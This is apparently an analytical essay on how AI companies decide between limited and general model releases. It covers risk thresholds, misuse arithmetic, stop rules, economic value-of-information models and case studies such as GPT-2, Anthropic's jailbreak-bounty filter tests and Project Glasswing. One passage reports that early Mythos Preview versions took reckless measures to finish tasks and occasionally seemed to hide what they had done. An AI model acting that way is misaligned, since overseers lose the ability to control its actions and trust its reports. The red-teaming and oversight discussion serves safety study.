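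Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company start by setting a risk limit. The company then models how a capability could lead to harm, finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and makes that level its capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on whether tests show that a model has reached the threshold. The company can also use its risk estimate directly in a release decision, for example through a rule that it must notify its board if the risk looks too high, but the estimate should not determine the decision.

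Someone still needs an unreliable estimate to set the threshold, but they can make it months before a launch, when less money depends on the answer and outsiders have time to criticise it. Koessler and colleagues would also prefer regulators to set the limits, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

### What later work added

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommended basing thresholds on the likelihood of harm and the setting in which a model is used, as well as on its abilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) then tried to produce the missing estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They start with a specific scenario that sets out who attacks, whom they attack and how. They estimate how many attackers there would be without AI, how often each would try, how likely each step would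 be to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if attackers had a model with a given test score, and give a range as well as a best guess. A computer draws many combinations of values from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses, which a company can use to find, say, the chance of more than $1 billion in damage in a year.

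*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Nine human experts worked through one of the scenarios, and the researchers also had language models simulate experts to produce more estimates. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the humans', and the gap grew as the test tasks became harder. A company that relied on such estimates might therefore approve releases that are too risky, especially of its strongest models.

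The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that others could pinpoint disagreements, which is hard to do with words like "significant".

The risk of hacking is one of the easier ones to estimate, because experts can draw on decades of cybercrime. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found more disagreement about dangers such as misalignment, which have no such record. On severity, the experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes, which risk limits are mainly meant to prevent.

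Practice has changed less than the methods have. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often apply their capability thresholds without a safety margin for errors in their tests. One company's defence is that the science is still developing, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the company will operate with some risk tolerance anyway and could at least state the one it uses now. This argument supports publishing a provisional number, but it is a poor reason to let that number decide a release.

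### What changes when fewer people have access

The expected number of serious misuses in a year is the number of users multiplied by the share who attempt one, the chance that safeguards fail, and the chance that the attempt then succeeds. A limited release makes this easier to estimate because the company can choose some of these numbers itself. The figures in the following illustration are invented, and the model is not Heron.

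| | General release | Limited release with weaker filters |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 5,000 |
| Share who attempt serious misuse | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the attempt then succeeds | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected serious misuses per year | 0.5 | 0.000025 |

Under general release, about 1,000 people try to misuse the system, 50 get past the safeguards, and the company should expect one serious misuse every two years. The limited release is 20,000 times safer because it has 20,000 times fewer users. Its filters are ten times more likely to fail, but vetting makes each user ten times less likely to attempt misuse, so the two effects cancel.

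The company can count its users, but it has to guess the other figures. Suppose that in the limited release, the share of users who attempt misuse is ten times higher than the company guessed, the filters never work, and attempts succeed ten times as often. The expected number of misuses is then 0.005 a year, still a hundredth of the original estimate for general release. A cap on users limits the number of possible attackers, one of the figures that Murray and colleagues' experts found hardest to agree on.

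The model's weights could also be stolen. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance each year that someone steals them, and a 0.5 chance that the thief then causes a serious misuse. Theft adds 0.0005 to the total risk, twenty times as much as all 5,000 users together, and admitting fewer users does not reduce it. Halving the chance of theft would lower the total risk by almost half, compared with about 2% for halving the number of users.

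If the company keeps the weights, a flat ban on the limited release avoids only the 0.000025, about 5% of the total, and leaves the 0.0005 from theft. Better security would reduce the total far more. This comparison assumes that the limited release does not make theft easier.

### Caps, vetting, filters and logs

A cap works only if the company controls every way to reach the model. In April 2026, a group of outsiders got around one without stealing the model's weights. They gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location partly from information leaked earlier. The group had used the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

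A cap also has to cover how much each customer can do, because one account running thousands of software agents may do more work than thousands of people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that companies selling access combine identity checks with limits on the rate of requests, and that they watch for customers who evade account restrictions or move to another service.

Vetting lowers the share of users who attempt misuse, but it doesn't stop an insider at an approved firm or a criminal who steals an approved user's password. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that users of a highly capable model should have a legitimate need, and that the company should be able to trace each use to an accountable party and revoke access. Vetted users are also likely to be more skilled than the public, so the illustration probably understates the risk of the limited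 release by using the same 0.01 chance of success for both groups.

Misuse filters lower the chance that an attempt gets through. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company combines them with other safeguards because a severe attack takes many steps, so the safeguards can miss one step and still stop the rest. OpenAI kept testing during the preview. It said in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*, "No evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow." It therefore set up a process to reproduce and fix newly discovered jailbreaks quickly.

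Logging does little by itself to prevent attacks, but the company needs logs to discover that its estimates were wrong, to find the account responsible for an attack, and to decide whether to stop the release.

### When a release ends or widens

An expiry date ends access by default, so someone has to argue for an extension. It also reduces exposure. If the invented limited release lasted three months, its user term would fall to a quarter of the yearly figure, though the risk of theft would continue for as long as the company kept the weights. However, the work may not be finished by the expiry date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that a release to defenders first should last until they reach concrete milestones, such as tested patches. A company could combine the two by setting a date on which access ends unless an independent reviewer confirms that the defenders need more time.

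Stop rules set in advance the conditions that would end or pause the release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends a release memorandum that states the period it covers, the evidence behind each estimate and what would reopen the decision. Managers who choose the stopping point only after a problem appears will be under pressure from customers and competitors to explain the problem away.

The company could reasonably pause the release after a single confirmed attempt at serious misuse. Under the invented estimate, each of the 5,000 users has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a year, so the company should expect 0.005 attempts a year and has about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one. A confirmed attempt would therefore be much better evidence that the estimate was too low than that the company had been unlucky. If the true share were one in 1,000, the company should expect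 five attempts a year, with over a 99% chance of at least one. Even if the logs caught only half of all attempts, this rule would trigger a pause within the year about 92% of the time.

A stop rule is useful only if the company can withdraw the model. Withdrawal can be partial. After Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government let it restore Mythos to a select group of organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Companies can also widen access one group at a time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends such stages even for developers who plan to publish the weights eventually, because they can still adjust their safeguards and release plans before publication.

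### The comparison with clinical trials

Drug developers have long widened access to new drugs in steps. A phase 1 trial typically gives a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to assess safety and dose. Phase 2 may involve several hundred patients and phase 3 several thousand, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. Before a trial begins, its organizers decide when anyone may examine the interim results and what would justify stopping, and they write these rules into the protocol. They set the rules early because someone who checks the data often enough will eventually see an alarming or encouraging pattern by chance.

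Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians. The board can see which patients received the drug and how they are doing, while the company and the treating doctors usually cannot. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is causing harm, if the drug clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to show anything useful. The company normally makes the final decision, but ignoring the board's advice would be hard to defend to a regulator.

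In most limited releases today, the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether the release is going well. The company could give an outside board direct access to its logs, agree with the board before launch on rules for stopping the release, and publish its reasons whenever it overrules one of the board's recommendations.

The comparison with drug trials is imperfect. Trial participants consent to the risk and bear most of it themselves, while the victims of a cyberattack usually have not consented. Attackers also search for jailbreaks and share them online, and a drug trial faces no such adversary. Finally, vetted security teams are not representative of the public, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how other people would use the model.

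Small trials also miss rare harms. If none of 5,000 users attempts serious misuse in a year, a standard statistical rule implies that the true share of users who attempt it could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 5,000, or 0.0006. That is 60 times the share assumed for the general release. So even a trial with no attempts would not justify expanding from 5,000 users to 100 million, although it might justify expanding to 50,000.

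### Where the bound fails

Publishing the weights removes the user cap, the logs, the expiry date and the option of withdrawal. If 100 million people ran the invented model without working safeguards, the expected number of serious misuses would rise from 0.5 to 10 a year. Some researchers are working on an intermediate option, in which the developer releases part of a model and keeps the rest on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists theft of the withheld part as an unsolved problem. A thief who copies a complete set of weights also escapes the user cap and the other controls, and the developer may not know about the theft.

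A bound can also fail because safeguards fail together. Three independent filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only one attack in 8,000. If the same attacks get past all three, the filters together still miss 5%. Murray and colleagues warn that simple methods of combining safety arguments often assume independence when they should not. The general release is especially exposed because all 1,000 would-be attackers could use a posted jailbreak. If it always works, the expected number of misuses again rises to 10 a year. In the limited release, where the filters already fail half the time, the same jailbreak would only double the user term.

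Risk is hardest to bound when the possible harm has no known maximum size. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment appears to be infinite. Any positive probability then gives an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives the same result for a release to fifty people as for a release to everyone.

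The problem can arise even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss, a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss and a 0.01% chance of a $100 billion loss, with each further tenfold loss ten times less likely. Each size adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on the largest loss the analysts include. A limit with the Dutch slope, starting from the same 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, would keep the total to about $11 million, because each larger size would add only a tenth as much as the one before. But the limit for a $1 trillion loss would then be one in 100 million a year, and no current method can show that an AI model meets it.

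For models with that kind of potential, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a "Capability Boundary" above which developers should not build or deploy a system, no matter how few people would have access to it.

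## When is the evidence from a release worth its risk?

For models below any such boundary, a company that can limit the risk of a release still has to ask whether it would learn enough to justify the remaining risk. AI companies and economists have studied this question, and their answers depend largely on whether a company can get the important evidence without people using the model.

### The case for learning by release

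OpenAI releases a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and uses its experience with one to make the next safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do people's mental work as well as they can, to arrive in a sudden jump. A company that expects a jump can only practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which OpenAI says it did when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2 over fears of malicious use. It now expects steady progress, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

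OpenAI also wants releases to give society time to adapt. *Our approach to AI safety* adds that people contribute more to the debate about AI once they have used it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence for starting with limited access and monitoring it closely. But it is weaker evidence that a company needs outside customers to find such failures, because the users were OpenAI's own staff.

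Iterative deployment also depends on progress staying gradual. If a new model can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not, a year of experience with the predecessor may not help much. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says it might restrict a model to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed, if the model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought this a strong statement given its assumptions, but disagreed with several of them.

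Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the statement's burden of proof, which he thought inclined the company to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would be an odd rule for a company that releases models to learn about them, since it would be treating a lack of evidence as permission to release.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should publish rough safety commitments, try them and fix what goes wrong, much as they do with products. Supporters of early release sometimes see him as an ally, but he is writing about releasing risk-management practices early, not AI systems. He argues that other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, and that some questions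 about AI may have no well-grounded answer until dangerous systems exist. He therefore thinks it is unrealistic either to halt AI until the science is ready or to put off all safety rules until then. He would judge a company less by the rigour of its first draft than by how often it revises the draft and whether it resolves the questions it listed as open.

A company may be unable to reverse the effects of a bad release the way it can rewrite a bad draft of a policy. Karnofsky's argument is also compatible with a flat ban, because a company could publish a provisional ban and revise it as evidence came in. The evidence he says is missing requires dangerous systems to exist, but they don't have to be on sale. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revisions to its policy eventually removed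 its promise to pause, so iteration can loosen a policy as well as improve it.

### What a trial is worth

The value of information is how much gathering evidence first is expected to improve a later decision. Suppose a company thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being hazardous. General release would gain 5 if the model is safe and lose 100 if it is hazardous, in whatever units the company uses. The company could also run a trial, a limited release that loses 2 if the model is hazardous. The trial would detect a hazardous model 80% of the time and never flag a safe one.

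| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Average result if hazardous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release now | +5 | −100 | −5.5 |
| Flat ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial, then general release if it passes | +5 | −22 | +2.3 |

If the model is hazardous, the company loses 2 during the trial and has a 20% chance of missing the hazard and losing another 100, for an average loss of 22. Across both cases, the company expects to gain 4.5 from safe models, lose 2 from hazards that the trial misses, and lose 0.2 during the trial. The expected net gain of 2.3 is better than the ban's 0 and much better than the result of releasing now.

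The trial is worth running only because its result can change the company's decision. General release is worth its risk when the chance that the model is hazardous is below about 4.8%. Without the trial, that chance is 10%, so the company should refuse. A clean trial lowers it to about 2.2%, which is low enough to justify general release.

If the trial detected fewer than 57% of hazards, its expected value would be negative and the ban would be better. If it detected fewer than 55%, the company should refuse general release even after a clean result, so the trial could not affect the decision. The trial is also not worth running if the loss during it exceeds 25, a quarter of the loss from general release. With 80% detection and a trial loss of 2, it is worth running as long as the initial chance of a hazard is below about 18.5%.

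When the possible disaster is larger, a trial must detect a larger share of hazards to be worthwhile. If general release of a hazardous model would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the trial would have to detect almost 96% of hazards, even though the loss from the trial itself would still be only 2.

The company should also compare the trial with what it could learn without a release. Suppose a laboratory test is harmless and detects 60% of hazards. Relying on that test alone would be worth 0.5. If a trial then caught 80% of the hazards the test missed, doing both would be worth about 3.6. But if the laboratory test detected 80% of hazards, relying on it alone would be worth 2.5, more than the 2.3 from the trial alone. A company that justifies a release by what it will learn should therefore be able to identify what it could not have learned from its own tests.

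All these calculations depend on who bears the losses. Suppose the trial delays the launch, at a loss of 1, and the company would bear only a tenth of any harm. For the company, releasing now is worth 3.5 and running the trial first is worth about 3.3, so it would skip the trial. For society, releasing now is worth −5.5 and running the trial first is worth 1.3.

### What a clean trial proves

The 80% detection rate matters most in this example, and a real trial is unlikely to reach it for rare failures. Suppose each use of a model has the same small chance *p* of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a trial with no failures. This is the rule applied earlier to 5,000 users.

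After 10,000 clean uses, the bound is 3 in 10,000. That is useful if the company is worried about a fault that occurs once in every thousand uses, because such a fault would almost certainly have appeared. But if the model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe per use, the same trial would detect the hazard only 1% of the time, far short of the 57% needed in the example. If the company then put the model on general release, it should expect about 100 catastrophes in 100 million uses.

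The company would need about three million independent clean uses to bring the bound down to one in a million. If fifty security teams make 200 requests each, the company has 10,000 uses, but each team probably repeats similar tasks. If all of a team's requests succeed or fail together, the company has only fifty independent observations, and the bound is about 6%.

Vetted users are not representative of the public, so a company can learn more from them about whether a model exceeds its instructions than about how criminals would exploit it. Because vetted users are skilled at finding faults, it is more reassuring about the model's own mistakes when they find none, but the public may still give the model tasks that no security team would think of.

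One response is to count warning signs instead of disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with an independent chance of 1 in 100: a user makes a dangerous request, the filter misses it and the monitor fails to stop the task. In 10,000 uses, the company should see about 100 dangerous requests and about one that gets past the filter. It can estimate the first probability fairly well, the second badly and the third not at all. To improve the last two estimates, it could have testers attack the filter and the monitor directly. As with layered filters, though, multiplying the probabilities understates the risk if the failures tend to occur together.

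Trials are better at finding reasons to stop than at justifying general release, because a single confirmed failure proves that a fault exists, while thousands of uses without a failure only put an upper limit on how common faults can be.

### Why irreversible harm favours waiting

Economists began to analyse this kind of choice in the 1970s, in work on forests and dams. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, similarly found that uncertainty about environmental damage can reduce a project's net benefit and justify restricting the project.

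The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would gain 1 this year, and from next year would have an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 20. Publishing now has an expected value of 1 + 8 − 4 = 5. Publishing next year regardless has an expected value of 4, so a company that compares only these two values will publish now.

But suppose that by next year researchers will know whether the model is harmful. The company can then publish only in the good case, which is worth 8. Publishing now would give up an expected 3, because the company could no longer act on what the researchers found. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it is 4, the difference in value between waiting with the prospect of learning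 and waiting without it.

An irreversible step can still be right. If publication would gain 5 this year instead of 1, publishing now would be worth 9 and waiting 8. Arrow and Fisher argued that decision-makers should count the lost flexibility against an irreversible action, not that such actions are always wrong.

Later economists questioned how general the result was, especially when a decision-maker can choose how much to invest instead of investing everything or nothing. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reviewed those challenges and concluded that the case for delay holds widely, with exceptions they considered special and probably unimportant in practice.

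A more important objection for AI is that the example assumed researchers would learn the truth whether or not the company published. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where the information comes only from going ahead. If nobody can learn whether the weights are harmful until someone publishes them, the company learns nothing by waiting a year. It is again comparing 5 with 4, so it should publish now.

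Fisher and Hanemann used oil drilling off the California coast to explain the difference between learning that requires development and learning that is independent of it. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil, but biologists can study whether a threatened plant has medical uses without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the better description when the uncertainty was about environmental harm. They also asked how much development it takes to get the information. The critic they were answering had assumed that any development at all would reveal everything, in which case a very small amount would be enough.

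### Should society adopt AI gradually or quickly?

Two models from the 2020s apply these ideas to AI and have different policy implications. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

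Society does not know at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it more confident that none is. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 uneventful years, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

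If the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster growth can increase the damage, and when the long-run benefits are enormous, a short delay loses only a small part of them. In the same example, raising the technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year lengthens the time to full adoption to almost 60 years. In sectors where the damage would be small, a technology that improves faster should spread faster. These timescales are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take decades to appear.

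Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the harm. A tax on use could correct this, but it would often have to differ by sector, and regulators may not know enough to set it. A simpler policy is to let low-damage sectors adopt freely and impose a flat ban on high-damage sectors for a fixed time. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving firms alone.

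*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes a different assumption about learning. In its model, society has two periods in which to use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. Society therefore learns nothing without adoption, while full adoption reveals for certain whether AI is harmful.

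If society learns about a technology's harms by adopting it, being able to reverse that adoption favours moving faster. A planner may even accept an expected loss in the first period, because any harm that adoption reveals can be avoided in the second. Gans shows that this reason to hurry disappears if knowledge arrives without adoption, which he calls "lab learning". He compares each kind of learning with a world in which nobody learns anything.

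| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| Without use | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

The most useful case for release decisions is one where adoption is irreversible and only use reveals harm. An optimist who would otherwise release to everyone has a reason to limit adoption at first, since early use may reveal harm, and a pessimist who would otherwise refuse has a reason to allow some use, since it may reveal none. With the earlier payoffs, a gain of 5 or a loss of 100, and the second period weighted at 90% of the first, the optimist would cut first-period adoption from 100% to about 61% at a 4% chance of harm. At a 5% chance, the pessimist would raise it from zero to about 47%. At 10%, the figure in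 the trial example, the pessimist would still refuse.

The two models therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about where evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the speed of learning does not depend on how many sectors adopt the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. Gans assumes that evidence comes only from adoption. The strength of the case for speed then depends on reversibility.

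Gans's model may understate how useful a small trial is, because in it the chance of detecting harm rises only in proportion to exposure. The trial in the earlier example was valuable because it detected 80% of hazards while causing only 2% of the loss from general release. If it had detected only 2% of hazards, a clean result would have lowered the chance of harm from 10% to 9.8%, and the company would still have refused. A ratio like the one in the example is plausible when early users find the common faults quickly and later users mostly encounter the same ones. It is much less plausible for faults that occur once in a million uses.

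In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans argues that society should run more small-scale experiments while it can still limit the damage, rather than pause development.

### Later replies

Economists outside AI had already studied decisions where the only way to learn is to commit. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for delay can disappear when only an irreversible step produces new information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

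*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how people learn about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. In the model, some side effects become visible only after both. A thousand people using an AI system for a year may reveal something that a million people using it for a day would not, so a company cannot always make up for a short trial by inviting more users.

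A firm may know more than its regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. One proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand in each period. The regulator works out the path it would choose itself with the information it has, forbids the firm to go beyond it, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A firm with private reasons for caution can go more slowly. There is a proof that no other policy gives a better worst-case result across the kinds of firm and ways of learning it covers.

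The speed limit resembles a staged release, and it can include a flat ban, since the cap may stay at zero until the evidence improves. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap and judge the benefits and harms of each level of use, and that expansion is irreversible. The last assumption fits published weights well, but access through a company's own servers only partly. A company can switch off such access, but Acemoglu and Lensman point out that schools may be unable to stop relying on language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

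*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) offers a similar middle course to firms that buy AI. It compares deploying immediately, waiting, and paying for a pilot, in which the firm learns how to use AI in its own organisation while leaving the larger decision open. A firm that waits can still deploy later, but it does not gain this knowledge. As with drug trials, the comparison to AI releases is imperfect, because the people whom a dangerous release could harm have not agreed to the risk.

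*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, looks at learning through safety research instead of release. It models a company that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. One policy is to spend all its computing power on safety research first, then follow the original development path. Because its computing power keeps growing, the company can later follow that path with a smaller share of it and use the rest for more safety research.

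In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A version of the learn-first policy reduces this to 8% but gives up 13% of the value customers would have received over five years. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan also shows why a pause is not automatically safe. It avoids the danger of building stronger models, but models already in use remain dangerous throughout, and knowledge gained during the pause is worth less if it does not apply to later models.

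### Which evidence requires a release?

Fisher and Hanemann treated whether learning is independent or dependent as a question of fact, and for AI the answer differs by hazard. A company can use controlled uplift trials to learn a good deal about how much a model helps people make biological weapons. A general release would add evidence about how many people ask and how they phrase their requests, but the most decisive evidence would be an attack. The case for learning by release is therefore weak for this hazard, and waiting for better laboratory methods is valuable.

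Tests can miss faults in how a model carries out long tasks, because realistic work is hard to reproduce. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company's own staff can find many of these faults. The company may need outside users to find others, since its staff work with its own software and habits. It is likely to learn more from a small group of varied users than from a large group doing the same work.

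AI's effects on society often appear only once many people use it. Gans notes that laboratory studies may catch the direct effects of AI but miss how people adjust to it. In schools, for example, AI may discourage students by making assessment harder but also give them new ways to learn, and the harm could show up in a short study before the benefit does. A trial with fifty vetted firms would reveal almost nothing about either. These harms usually build gradually, which gives a company or government some chance to respond, provided someone is measuring them and schools can still change course.

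## What have limited releases taught so far?

AI companies have given models to restricted groups often enough to compare what they hoped to learn with what they learned. Four of the five cases below are limited or staged releases. The fifth, Anthropic's Fable 5, was a general release, but it followed a limited one, and a government order interrupted it after three days.

| Case | Start | Who got access | Main limits |
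|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Anyone, but at first only to the smallest version | No public access to the largest version for nine months |
| Filter tests (Anthropic) | Results from early 2025 | 183 invited participants, then 339 members of the public | A test system, open for a short period |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then some 150 more | Defensive security work only, with monitoring but no blocking |
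| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | Any customer | Filters on hacking requests |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 26 June 2026 | About 20 partners approved by the US government | Filters on, no access through ChatGPT |

### Two early experiments

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it at first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It published versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each release included the model's weights (the values of its parameters), which OpenAI could not take back once published, so it could only decide whether to publish the next version.

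Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the largest version with four research groups. Readers in a Cornell University survey rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last increase in size made the text only slightly more convincing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence of real misuse during the nine months. Only this last finding required publication, since researchers could study credibility and propaganda with a private copy. The wait achieved less than OpenAI had planned, because two computer science graduates published a replica of the full model in August.

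Anthropic tested its misuse filters for a narrower purpose, to find out whether outsiders could get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one technique that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months, and nobody found one. But the filters blocked too many harmless requests to be usable in a product, so Anthropic built a version that blocked far fewer.

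In February 2025 the company put the new version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four people got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

The first round found no universal jailbreak, but this was not strong evidence that the filters would hold. If people find one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours of work, a 3,000-hour test has about a 44% chance of finding none. The results therefore don't show that the second set of filters was weaker or that the public is more inventive than invited experts, though either may be true.

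Anthropic's staff would have struggled to learn this alone. They had already run 10,000 machine-written attacks against the new filters, and 4.4% got through, compared with 86% when the filters were off, but facing a person who studies each refusal and tries something else is a different test. Still, Anthropic got this evidence by opening a demonstration that it could close, without having to sell anything.

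### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company was worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before giving most employees access, which it had never done before. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, gives these hacking abilities as the main reason for not selling the model. They could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have them first.

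According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's decision to restrict the release did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose thresholds do not cover hacking. For the dangers the policy does cover, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low, and it expected the risk from new biological weapons to stay low even under general release. Anthropic therefore made one of the most restrictive release decisions of the year at its own discretion, and no written rule determined when the restriction would end.

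Before any partner used the model, Anthropic already knew a good deal about its limits from outside testers, who had tried an early version on simulated networks. That version completed a corporate network attack that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched test environment. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself.

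Anthropic staff had also seen earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seem to hide what they had done. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk of any of its models, because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less.

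Anthropic (2026) announced the limited release, called Project Glasswing, the same day. Its first participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Automated monitors looked for three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent use, such as writing a computer worm; those with some innocent uses, such as developing a working attack; and those that are usually innocent, such as searching for flaws. The monitors did not block any requests, because defenders sometimes need to make the second and third kinds. Anthropic planned to turn on blocking for a general release, so Glasswing tested the model without the safeguard that a general release would mostly depend on.

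### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Reports on Glasswing often mix two efforts. Partners used the model to search their own software, much of it private, while Anthropic used it to scan open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Only the partners' searches required Anthropic to give outsiders access to the model.

Most of the partners' results come from Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

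These figures suggest a large benefit, but Anthropic selected them, and few outsiders can check them. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) raised this problem in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He welcomed the discoveries but found the data odd, since almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's reason for withholding them is the software industry's custom of keeping a flaw secret for about 90 days so that the software's owner can repair it. That reason is sound, but it means outsiders can hardly tell good results from exaggerated ones for the first few months.

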